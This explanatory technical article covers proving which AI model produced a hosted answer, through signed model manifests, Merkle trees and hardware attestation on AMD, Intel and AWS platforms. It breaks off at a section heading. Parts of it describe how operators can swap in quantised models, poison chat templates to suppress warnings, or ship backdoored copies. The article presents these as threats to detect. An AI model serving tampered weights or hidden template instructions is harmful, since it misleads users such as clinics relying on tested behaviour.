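# Proving which AI model ran: signed releases and hardware attestation

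## The claim to be proved and the tools for proving it

Most people and organisations that use a large language model send text to a company that hosts the model and read the reply. Verifying model identity means establishing which model produced the reply, on evidence stronger than the host's word. The approach described here combines two tools. A signed release manifest lists the files that make up one published version of a model, with a short code computed from the contents of each file. Hardware attestation is a statement of which software started in an isolated part of a machine, signed with a key held inside a processor. It takes several steps of argument to connect the published files and the software running on a remote server to a particular reply.

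### A clinic and its 140 GB model

Suppose a clinic uses a hosted model to summarise patient records. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which its developer has published. Its files total 140 GB, about the size of 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The clinic owns no machine that could run the model, so it pays an operator, the party that runs the servers. The clinic tested this model before choosing it and wants to know that the same model is answering its requests, not a cheaper or altered one.

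The operator has a financial reason to serve something else. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, a form of rounding called quantisation, would shrink the 140 GB to about 35 GB and reduce hardware costs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) singles this out as the cheat that saves money while keeping nominally the same weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues' *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists other substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, or a further-trained variant. It also mentions a more innocent cause, which is that an overloaded operator may send requests to whichever variant has room.

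It is hard to say how often ordinary hosts of open-weight models do this, but there is better evidence about unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these "shadow APIs" and tested three of them closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that compares an endpoint's answers with the named model's typical answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that a changed score does not identify its cause, and that even a match with another model's typical answers supports but does not prove substitution. Still, a clinic that reads one fluent summary at a time could easily miss a drop in accuracy that large.

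The clinic may not be able to tell which model ran from the text it receives. Let P(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. Cai and colleagues have the auditor test whether P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for the prompts x that matter, where P_spec belongs to the advertised model and P_actual to the one the operator runs. When they trained classifiers to tell original models from copies quantised to eight bits, accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. Outputs can also differ when the host is honest. With two small models and random sampling switched off, the outputs of hosted services never exactly matched the researchers' local runs over 100 prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports more success in detecting a small model quantised to four bits, though only with prompts that draw out highly varied answers.

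Another mismatch is that a statistical audit compares distributions of answers over many requests, while the clinic asked where one answer came from.

### The claim in six premises

The clinic wants to prove that *release R computed this answer under conditions C*. A release is a fixed set of model files published under one name and version. It includes the weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes) and the chat template (which wraps the user's message in the markers the model uses). The conditions are everything else that affects the answer or the evidence for it, such as the version of the serving software, the numerical precision, any instructions the operator adds before the clinic's text, and the security settings of the hardware.

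Some recent designs compress nearly all of this into a single signed line. In *KNOX* (2026), a system for running models under regulatory supervision, the signed assertion is that output y came from the model whose weights have a given hash, on input x, inside a named pairing of protected processor and graphics chip. A reader who accepts that line accepts a good deal at once. Taken apart, the clinic's claim needs six premises:

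1. R names a definite set of files. If the developer changes the chat template and keeps the product name, two different things share that name.
2. The report describes the environment that ran. An operator could keep one honest machine, collect its genuine report, and show that report to customers whose requests go to another machine.
3. That environment could load only those files. The serving software may be exactly the right version and still read its 140 GB from a disk that the operator has filled with something else.
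4. This answer came from that environment. Requests often pass through a router, a gateway that forwards them to one of several services, and Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that a client cannot tell from outside whether a router returned the real response or a substitute.
5. The expected measurements are the right ones. Someone has to say in advance what a correct system looks like, and a match against a wrong list is worthless.
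6. The hardware's report is true. Anyone who extracts the signing key from a chip can sign whatever report they like.

Each of these premises can fail while the other five hold, so evidence for one does not make up for a gap in another. The word "only" in the premise about loading matters because, if the environment accepts either R or a quantised copy, the clinic must take the operator's word for which one it loaded, however good the rest of the evidence is. *AEX* (2026) treats tying an answer to a server as a separate design problem of how an existing service can attach checkable evidence that a particular request belongs with a particular response.

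Even with all six, the clinic has learned nothing about whether the summary is any good. As Bicakci (2026) writes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Identity gives the clinic a reason to think that its earlier tests concern the same model that is answering now. If those tests were poor, or if the model tends to overlook drug interactions, an attested answer has the same faults as an unattested one. The clinic needs separate evidence of how the release behaves.

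### Hashes, signatures and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is one word or 140 GB. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. The most important property here is collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. If the clinic has the hash of the correct files and a server's files hash to the same value, the server's files are identical to the correct ones. The hash identifies the files but does not describe their contents.

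The holder of a private key computes a digital signature over some bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The standard security requirement, as Xie and colleagues state it, is that an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of its own choosing still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the key signed exactly those bytes, but not that their content is true. If the operator signs a note reading "release R produced this", the clinic has what *FlashProve-Next* (2026) calls "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This is why the key behind an attestation is kept in hardware that is supposed to prevent the operator from using it at will.

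Hashing 140 GB in one pass means that a machine must read all of the data to check any part of it. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. Suppose we split the data into four 35 GB blocks, B1 to B4. H denotes the hash function, and ‖ denotes joining two strings end to end.

- Hash each block: h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), h3 = H(B3), h4 = H(B4).
- Hash the results in pairs: h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4).
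- Hash the pair: root = H(h12 ‖ h34).

The clinic needs to trust only the root. To prove that B3 belongs to the release, someone supplies B3, h4 and h12. The clinic computes h3 from B3, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the trusted root, B3 is genuine, and nobody had to read the other 105 GB. Doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to the proof. Cut into blocks of 4,096 bytes, the same files make about 34 million blocks, and a proof for any one of them takes at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

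*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines these pieces in a typical way. The system hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the digest for every later answer, computes Merkle roots to commit to lists of items, and signs the result.

### Enclaves, measurements and nonces

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a machine, here usually a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of an enclave: even the operating system's kernel cannot reach its memory, debugging features that could expose or alter the running program are off, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

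That last property requires more than isolation, because isolation alone doesn't let a remote party check what is being isolated. As the software loads, the platform computes a measurement, a hash of the software or its configuration, and stores it where the software cannot rewrite it. The hardware can then sign an attestation report, which states those measurements and the enclave's security state. The report also has a field called the report data, which the software inside the enclave fills in.

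A measurement taken at start-up doesn't cover software or data loaded later. Switzerland's cyber-security agency, NCSC, says that an older kind of measuring chip gives assurance only until the machine loads unknown software, which it eventually will. For the clinic this problem comes early, because the 140 GB of weights may well be loaded after the measured software has started.

A signed report can also be out of date. An operator could save a good report from Monday, change the software on Tuesday and keep showing the old report. The usual remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checking party picks for one use and that must appear in the signed report. If it does, the hardware must have signed the report after the nonce was picked. Timestamps would also work if the enclave had a clock it could trust, but Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS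 (RATS) Architecture* that the only clock available to many enclaves is outside them. They also note that, even with a nonce, the signed values may be much older than the signature, and the state of the machine may change a moment after signing.

### Who does what

Remote attestation is the procedure by which one machine gives another evidence about its own state. RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force that supplies the vocabulary most later work uses. One of its opening examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. Five of the roles it defines matter here.

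| Role | What it contributes | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence about its own state, here the attestation report | The operator's server and its enclave |
| Endorser | A signed assurance that the attester can measure and sign properly | The maker of the processor |
| Reference value provider | The measurements that correct software should show | Whoever publishes the expected hashes for the serving software |
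| Verifier | A result, reached by comparing the evidence with the reference values and endorsements | An independent checking service, or a program on the clinic's own computer |
| Relying party | The decision to act on that result | The clinic |

One organisation may hold several of these roles, which causes much of the trouble in practice. An operator that supplies both the server and the expected hashes is being checked against its own list. If the software is also secret, no outsider can work out the right hash independently. The verifier then learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", according to *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026).

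Each layer of a computer can measure the layer above it, but nothing measures the bottom one, so an endorser has to vouch for it. For Cai and colleagues, the method's central trade is that the clinic relies on the integrity of the hardware manufacturer instead of the honesty of the operator. The clinic still has to trust someone, but this looks like a good trade when the operator gains from cheating and the manufacturer does not.

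### One exchange, step by step

Products differ in detail, but an attestation exchange for the clinic would run roughly as follows.

1. Before any request, the chip maker equips each processor with a signing key and issues certificates that let others recognise it. The reference value provider publishes the expected measurements.
2. The operator starts the server. The platform measures the software as it loads into the enclave.
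3. The software inside the enclave creates a fresh key pair and keeps the private key there.
4. The verifier picks a nonce, and the clinic's software passes it to the server.
5. The enclave's software puts the nonce and a hash of its public key into the report data and asks the hardware for a report. The hardware signs the measurements, the security state and the report data together.
6. The clinic's software receives the report and forwards it to the verifier.
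7. The verifier makes the three checks that Bicakci lists: that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the measurement matches a reference value, and that the nonce is fresh. It then signs a result and returns it.
8. The clinic applies its own policy to the result. If satisfied, it opens an encrypted connection, makes sure that the far end holds the key named in the report, and only then sends the patient's record.

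Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model, after an employer's check with an applicant's previous employers. In their alternative, the passport model, the server takes its report to the verifier, gets a signed result, and shows the same result to every customer. This saves everyone work, but each customer then has to check how old the result is. In both models, the clinic distrusts the server until it receives a satisfactory result.

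The public key in the report data shows that the clinic's connection ends at the enclave the report describes, provided the private key has never left that enclave. If the report data did not include the public key, the clinic would know only that some enclave is in good order, and its connection could end at any machine.

The exchange supports only one part of the six-premise argument, the claim that the report describes the environment the clinic is talking to. It assumes that the reference values are right and that the hardware reports truthfully. It does not cover the 140 GB of weights unless the measured software also hashes the weights it loads and puts that hash into the evidence, as Imamura suggests for a model behind an open-source server. The verifier then trusts the hash because it has checked the code that computed it. The exchange also does not tie any answer to the server, because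 the server has not yet returned one.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Xie and colleagues include the verifier, the software that does the checking, along with the enclave and the hardware. If the clinic's program skips the comparison in step 7, the clinic has no guarantee, even if the enclave works perfectly.

### Secrecy, integrity and identity

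Operators usually sell enclaves as a privacy product, under the name confidential computing, which can lead customers to confuse privacy with proof of which program is running. *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes the technology, lists data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity as an enclave's three main attributes. The Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes confidentiality as stopping unauthorised viewing, and integrity as preventing or detecting unauthorised changes. An enclave can have both properties, as described, without showing a customer which program is inside.

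The formal games that Xie and colleagues use to define their guarantees make the difference easier to see. In the confidentiality game, the attacker submits two secrets that look alike from outside, and the enclave processes one of them. The attacker must not be able to guess which one with more than a negligible advantage over chance. In the game for integrity of computation, the attacker tries to get a client to accept an output other than the one the loaded program produces on that input. In a third game, the attacker tries to pass off a report of a measurement, input and output that no enclave ever produced. Only this last game concerns the identity of the software, and only for a client that knows which measurement to expect.

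An enclave could therefore keep the clinic's records secret, run its program without interference, and still be running the 35 GB model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's scheme for protecting user data, letting the user verify that the workload is genuine is an optional requirement. Without it, the data may still be safe, but the user has to trust the model's owner as well as the service provider. Conversely, an operator could prove exactly which files it loaded and then publish every prompt.

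Xie and colleagues' own system shows that a design can provide some of these properties without the others. It runs a router in an enclave, so the client can check the router's code before sending anything, and the router's operator can't read or alter the traffic. The design assumes that the provider behind the router is honest and requires nothing from it. A clinic that reached its model this way would have strong evidence about 851 lines of relay code, but only the provider's word about the model.

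## What a signed release manifest identifies

The clinic's argument assumes that R names a definite set of files. Unlike a product name, a list of file hashes can specify that set. Google, NVIDIA and several other companies back a common standard for writing and signing such a list, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing software on 4 April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format as a standard that other software can implement.

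### From a folder to a signature file

A large release is usually a folder of files. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, recommends splitting weights into pieces of about 20 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The clinic's 140 GB would then be seven weight files, with the configuration, tokenizer and chat template beside them. Red Hat describes how the software signs a folder like this:

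1. It computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The format, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines, has one field for what the claim is about and another for the type of claim.
4. It signs the statement and stores statement and signature together in one envelope.
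5. It wraps the envelope in a bundle, a format from the open-source signing project Sigstore, and adds whatever a checker will need to test the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

Signing produces a separate file, called model.sig by default, that can be stored next to the model. Engineers call this a detached signature because adding it doesn't change the model's own files.

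Here is a simplified manifest for the clinic's model, with an invented name and invented, shortened hashes. The files ending in "safetensors" hold the weights.

```
subject:     example-70b-1.0      root hash  5e1b…a904
claim type:  model signature, version 1.0
left out:    git files, model.sig
files:
  chat_template.jinja                sha256  c07d…11f2
  config.json                        sha256  8a3e…60bd
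  model-00001-of-00007.safetensors   sha256  71f9…3c58
  (five more weight files)
  model-00007-of-00007.safetensors   sha256  e240…97aa
  tokenizer.json                     sha256  1d66…f80b
```

The root hash is a single value computed from the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests computing one so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one short string. If a signed record of an answer includes the model's hash, the root hash, 5e1b…a904, is the natural value to use.

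One signature covers the whole list so that a checker can detect files mixed from different releases. If the developer signed each file separately, an operator could combine the weights of version 1.0 with the chat template of version 0.9, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat gives this as an argument against signing files separately. Hashing them separately is still useful because a machine can hash several at once and a checker can see which one changed.

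### What the checker recomputes

According to the project's own description in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software verifies a model by first checking the signature on the statement, then hashing the model's files again and comparing the new list with the signed one. For the clinic's model, it has to read all 140 GB, which takes 70 seconds from disk at 2 GB a second. In a demonstration, Red Hat signs a small IBM model, deletes config.json and runs the check again, which fails with a mismatch error.

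The check's result also depends on its settings. Sigstore's change log, *Releases*, records that version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. With that option on, an operator could add a file and the check would still pass. If the serving software loads every file in the folder, the added file could change the model's answers.

The checking program can also be wrong. Before version 1.0.1, a bug in the command-line script made it also print that verification had passed after a failed check, and exit with the success code. An automated system that looked only at the exit code would have accepted altered files. An operator's statement that the files were verified is therefore stronger evidence if it includes the software version and the options used.

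### What the key says about the signer

The hashes identify the files the signer meant. The clinic also needs to know who the signer was, and OMS accepts several kinds of key that differ considerably in what they reveal about the signer.

The simplest is a long-lived key pair. Nothing in the bundle connects the key to a name, so the clinic has to learn from another source that the key belongs to the developer. According to Sigstore's documentation, a publisher has to make the public key easy to find while protecting it from tampering, and after a theft has to convince users that the replacement key is not the thief's. In a post to the oss-security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) suspects that newer signing tools have given up on distributing keys, a problem that the older system PGP at least tries to solve.

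A certificate attaches a name to the key. If the signer issued the certificate to itself, it chose the name, so the clinic learns no more than it would from the key alone. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a key before certifying that the key belongs to the named party. The clinic can rely on that check if it has an authentic copy of the authority's own certificate. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

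Sigstore's recommended method avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that names the account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, where the developer can look for signatures it did not make.

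To check such a signature, the clinic has to specify which account and login provider it expects. A match shows that someone who could log in to release@example.org at that time signed these files, but that person could be an attacker who had stolen the account. A clinic that has the wrong address can also be fooled, since an impostor can produce a valid signature as release@examp1e.org. The certificate can also identify an automated job, down to the code repository, workflow file and branch. This is more informative than a person's e-mail address because it points to the procedure that produced the files.

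The time of signing also matters. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that signed each model during upload under the uploader's account. This required no extra work from uploaders, which would help adoption. But the signature covers only the model as it reached the site, and CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It advises signing as early as possible and again on publication.

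### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA, an early adopter, says it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, a month before version 1.0 came out. Its example is an entry for Meta's Llama 3.1, which at 131.43 GB is close to the size of the clinic's model. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication and users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA vouches for this copy. To check whether the copy also matches what Meta released, the clinic would need hashes from Meta.

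The format has changed little since. Version 1.1.1, from October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026, and its package listing classed the software as alpha. Maruseac and colleagues had planned a section of the manifest for extra facts such as the model's version and training data, but it was not yet supported in June 2025. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the contributor ralphbean discusses how the signature should relate to separate statements about how a model was built and what went into it. In March, OpenSSF (2026) announced new groups on model history and on checking model integrity with graphics chips.

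*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), a study of how operators deliver models to their servers, found that producers sign their releases but that enforcement on the serving side "remains manual". The closest thing to an automatic check that it identifies is a Sigstore tool for Kubernetes, the software many operators use to run their services. The tool adds a verification step before any service that the operator has labelled for it, and Red Hat ships a version. The operator decides which services to label, and the clinic gains nothing from a signature that nobody checks.

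### When two releases count as the same model

Under a manifest, two releases are the same if they have the same file paths and the same bytes. The clinic wants to know whether the model answering now is the same as the one it tested in every respect that could affect a summary. Matching files don't guarantee this, and a release with different files can still meet the clinic's requirement.

| Change | Does the manifest's root hash change? | Would the clinic care? |
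|---|---|---|
| Someone requantises the weights to four bits | Yes | Yes, because its tests covered the 16-bit weights |
| The developer edits the tokenizer or chat template | Yes, if the manifest lists those files | Usually, because the edit can affect every request |
| The operator adds an adapter | No, if the adapter is stored elsewhere | Yes, because an adapter can retrain the model's habits |
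| The operator writes a new system prompt | No | Yes, if the prompt affects what summaries include |
| The operator shortens the context window | No, if a start-up option sets the limit | Yes, for long records |
| A product name routes requests to several models | There is no single hash | Yes, because tests of one model say little about another |

Requantising is the change operators are most tempted to make, and the resulting file cannot match the developer's manifest. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows that the original weights and the name of a rounding method do not determine one correct four-bit file, so there is no single correct hash that the developer could also publish.

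Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a file format popular for running models with rounded weights on ordinary computers. Its usual four-bit scheme divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a shared scale. The conversion program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy, and when two scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks. These differences occur because some compiled versions of the program merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. Starting from identical weights, default builds for two types of processor produced different bytes in three of the four formats tested. Turning off the merging made the bytes match in all four, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model and format they checked.

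Liu and Tsai then checked what publishers disclosed in 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. None recorded the build environment in full, partly because GGUF has no field for it. In four repositories that disclosed more than most, the model's description page did not give enough information to reproduce any of the four-bit files. After the researchers supplied the missing merging setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight published files exactly on one type of processor. The four-bit file from an older release never matched.

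The person who made a rounded copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that someone who has planted a backdoor in a copy can sign it just as validly. The signature identifies who made the copy but doesn't prove the copy's link to the original weights. It seems best for the clinic to treat a rounded copy as a separate release, with its own manifest and tests. Rebuilding the copy from the original would prove that the conversion was faithful, but not that the result is safe, because an attacker can prepare full-precision weights so that an honest conversion produces a harmful model.

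An unimportant difference can also change a hash. In two of the rebuilt eight-bit files, blocks that contained only zeros had different bytes on different processors but identical numerical values. Correcting a typo in a read-me file that the manifest lists would also change the root hash. In that case, the clinic can use the file-by-file list to see that the hashes of the weights, tokenizer and template are unchanged.

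If only the chat template had changed, the same list would show it, but that should reassure the clinic much less. A template is a few kilobytes of text that wraps every message the clinic sends. Someone could add an instruction to leave out certain warnings without changing the 140 GB of weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which demonstrates an attack at this layer, reports that publishers often sign only some of the files, such as the weights, while templates and metadata change after signing. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs blocks the attack. A developer who fixes an honest mistake in a template should therefore issue a new manifest, and the clinic should repeat at least some of its tests.

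An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the server combines with the original weights to change the model's behaviour. If the operator puts the adapter in the signed folder, a check with default settings finds an unlisted file and fails. If the adapter is in another folder, all the original files still match. CoSAI recommends that anyone who modifies a model attach a new signature to extend the record of its history. This works when the person making the change wants it known.

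A manifest provides even less evidence of system prompts, the instructions an operator adds. The operator can change them from one request to the next without changing any model file. Some chat templates include a default system prompt, which the manifest covers, but the operator can usually override it.

The release only partly determines the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Its configuration file typically states a maximum, but a start-up option can set a lower limit to save memory. A 60-page patient record might then lose its oldest pages before the model sees it, and the summary could omit an allergy that the model would otherwise have mentioned. In the clinic's claim, adapters, prompts and limits belong to the conditions C. No manifest of R covers them, so proving them requires other evidence.

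The premise about R fails for a routed product. If "Assistant Pro" sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, the name refers to a rule for choosing among releases. The operator could publish a manifest for each release, but the clinic would know only that one of them answered. A model's name can also hide the fact that it was built on another model. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) mentions the coding company Cursor's model Composer 2, which was partly built on another developer's Kimi 2.5.

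The Cisco toolkit compares features of the weights that tend to survive further training to assess whether two models share an ancestor. It could identify a model and its further-trained variant as related even when their hashes differ. This is useful to a company worried about licences or inherited flaws. The clinic needs matching hashes, a stricter test, because a relative of the model it tested may summarise records differently.

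### What follows from a valid signature

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account vouched for files with particular hashes, and a successful comparison shows that the files the checker read have those hashes. When Google announced version 1.0, it said that signatures let users verify that an application uses "exactly the model that was created by the developers", but the check alone cannot establish that.

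A release's signature does not expire. Sigstore designed its signatures so that users can verify them at any time, even after the certificate has lapsed. This is useful for archives, but a release the developer has withdrawn will also still verify. Suppose version 1.0 confuses two drugs with similar names and version 1.1 corrects the fault. An operator that never updated can show the clinic a valid signature for version 1.0. To learn that 1.0 is out of date, the clinic needs a current statement from the developer about which releases it supports.

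CoSAI also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It proposes signing claims about such properties, for instance a score on a named test. The clinic could then be sure that the developer had claimed the score, and could hold the developer to it, but it would still be relying on the developer's testing.

The check covers only stored files. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that Sigstore signs model files at rest and does not cover a model's outputs. CoSAI advises verifying the files immediately before the server loads the model from disk into memory, which narrows the gap between checking and loading. But when the operator performs both steps on its own machine, the clinic must trust the operator that both used the same files. The server can load the 35 GB copy from one folder while the 140 GB of files and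 their valid signature sit in another.

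## What the hardware measures about the environment

The clinic's second premise is that the attestation report describes the environment that ran. A nonce and a key in the report data help show that the report is fresh and comes from the right machine. Even with such a report, a verifier can draw the wrong conclusion if it compares one hash and ignores the other fields. The software may be the expected version while the host inspects it with a debugger, or while most of the computing happens on a graphics processor that the report does not cover. The fields also make "under conditions C" in the clinic's claim specific. Some conditions appear in the signed evidence, some rest on what the software inside the enclave reports, and others have no evidence.

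### Hashing the environment as it loads

The operator's hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, loads the enclave's initial contents into memory. The clinic has no reason to trust the hypervisor, so the processor hashes each piece as it arrives. AMD's specification for SEV-SNP, its technology for isolated virtual machines, uses three commands for this. The first starts a running hash. The second puts data into the enclave's memory and adds the same data to the hash, and the hypervisor can repeat it as needed. The third fixes the result as the launch measurement, and only then can the hypervisor start the virtual machine. If the hypervisor loads the wrong software, it cannot keep that software out of the hash.

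Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, gives the loader the further choice of whether to hash a page's contents. According to Intel (2025), adding a page of memory always puts the page's address into the hash, while a separate command hashes the page's contents in 256-byte chunks. The loader may skip the second command for a page that the enclave's own code will wipe before use. Skipping it changes the final value, so a hypervisor that skipped a page hashed in the reference build would produce a mismatch. But if the reference build leaves a page unhashed and the code then fails to wipe it, the operator could fill that page with anything and the measurement would still match.

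AMD's design also does not measure the contents of one page, which lists the processor's features using values supplied by the hypervisor. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that AMD's security processor checks these values against its own rules instead.

The first contents may be little more than boot firmware, the small program that starts the operating system. One way to cover the rest is to build hashes of later components into an earlier one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this in an attestation service for its ordinary virtual machines. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the boot program contains hashes of the programs it may load and blocks any that do not match. The hash of the boot program therefore identifies all the code that the machine will execute.

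The alternative is to record each component when it loads, which requires somewhere to keep the record that later software cannot rewrite.

### Registers that software can extend but not overwrite

A runtime register is a small store that starts at zero and that software can change in only one way. Intel's rule, which follows the design of an older measuring chip called a trusted platform module (TPM), is:

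new value = H(old value ‖ new digest)

H is SHA-384, a hash function related to SHA-256 but with a 48-byte output, and ‖ again joins two strings. Engineers call this operation extending the register. Suppose the clinic's server loads a kernel with digest k and then the serving software with digest s.

- Start: R0 = 48 zero bytes.
- The boot firmware records the kernel: R1 = H(R0 ‖ k).
- The kernel records the serving software: R2 = H(R1 ‖ s).

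Adding the two digests in the opposite order would have produced H(H(R0 ‖ s) ‖ k), which looks unrelated to R2. The order matters for security because a program can interfere with whatever loads after it.

Suppose the operator loads an altered kernel with digest k′ and wants to hide it. The register then holds H(R0 ‖ k′) instead of the expected value R1. Adding the unaltered kernel's digest k afterwards gives H(H(R0 ‖ k′) ‖ k), which is also wrong. To reach R1, the operator would have to find a digest x such that H(current value ‖ x) = R1, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Restarting the enclave resets the register to zero, but the server then has to load and record everything again.

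Linux makes Intel's registers available to programs as files, and the Linux kernel documentation (2025) specifies that writing 48 bytes to one of these files extends the register rather than replacing its value. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives a short Python command for trying a single step. The command joins 48 zero bytes to a machine's identifier, "i-1234567890abcdef0", and the resulting hash begins 08f996b5.

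The server also sends a log of the entries, because a verifier can't recover the list of programs from the 48-byte value. The verifier starts from zero and repeats the calculation using the log. If the result matches the value in the signed report, nobody has removed, changed or reordered an entry, and the verifier can then check each program in the log.

The runtime registers start at zero in every TDX enclave and accept whatever digest the software inside supplies, so the log is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. An operator could boot its own firmware, have it record the digests of the genuine kernel and serving software, and then run something else. The runtime registers would match their reference values. Only the launch measurement would differ, because the processor computes it before the firmware runs. A verifier therefore has to check the launch measurement first, and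 should trust each later entry only if a program it has already checked made that entry.

### The fields on three platforms

The names of the fields vary, and so does the party that vouches for them.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MEASUREMENT | MRTD | PCR0 (enclave image), PCR1 (kernel and start-up files), PCR2 (application) |
| Record of later software | A virtual TPM inside the enclave | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | The first 16 registers are locked from boot |
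| Configuration set at launch | HOST_DATA | MR_CONFIG_ID | PCR3 (the parent machine's access role), PCR4 (its identifier) |
| Debug state | A bit in the policy field | A bit in the attributes field | Debug mode turns every PCR to zero |
| Firmware version | Several version fields | Versions of the processor and the TDX Module | No measurement of the hypervisor |
| Who vouches for the report | A key unique to the chip | The processor, then a signed "quote" | Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor |

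The untrusted host chooses the values of HOST_DATA and MR_CONFIG_ID. They are still useful because the host must set them before the enclave starts and can't change them later. The processor copies them into the report without checking them, so a verifier learns nothing from them unless it compares them with expected values.

A TDX report needs an extra step before the clinic can check it. The processor protects the report with a secret key that never leaves the chip, so only the same machine can check it. The platform therefore has to convert the report into a quote, which carries a signature that a remote verifier can check.

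AMD also lets the host request a report about an enclave from outside. AMD's firmware marks such a report as the host's and fills its report data with zeros, so the host can't insert its own public key and pass it off as the enclave's.

Nitro Enclaves, the isolated virtual machines that AWS offers, require trust in the hypervisor. Each enclave has platform configuration registers (PCRs), a name taken from the TPM. According to a developer's note archived on Patchwork, these registers start at zero and the first 16 are locked from boot. The enclave can request a signed document containing their values, but the Nitro Hypervisor generates it. Imamura separates Nitro from the AMD and Intel designs for this reason, since those designs treat the hypervisor as a possible attacker. If the clinic's operator rents machines from Amazon, trusting the hypervisor may be acceptable, because Amazon is a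 third party with little to gain from the operator's substitution. If the clinic buys the answers from Amazon itself, Amazon is also the operator, and the clinic has to rely on the operator's own hypervisor for the evidence.

Amazon supplies part of the software inside the enclave too. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the build tools, and its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) found that the kernel, the attestation driver and the first program to run come as prebuilt binaries. Amazon's documentation names the source code for them, but Trail of Bits had no way to confirm that the binaries were built from it. PCR1 can show the clinic that the kernel is Amazon's usual one, but not what that kernel does.

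Some fields identify who approved the software without identifying the software itself. On Nitro, PCR8 is a measurement of the certificate that signed the enclave's image. AWS recommends it for flexibility, because an access rule based on PCR8 still works after the image changes. This flexibility is a weakness for the clinic, because an operator that holds the signing key can replace the serving software without changing PCR8. AMD's optional identity block is stricter, since it contains both the owner's signature and the expected launch measurement, which the firmware compares with the one it computed.

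### Settings that a matching hash can miss

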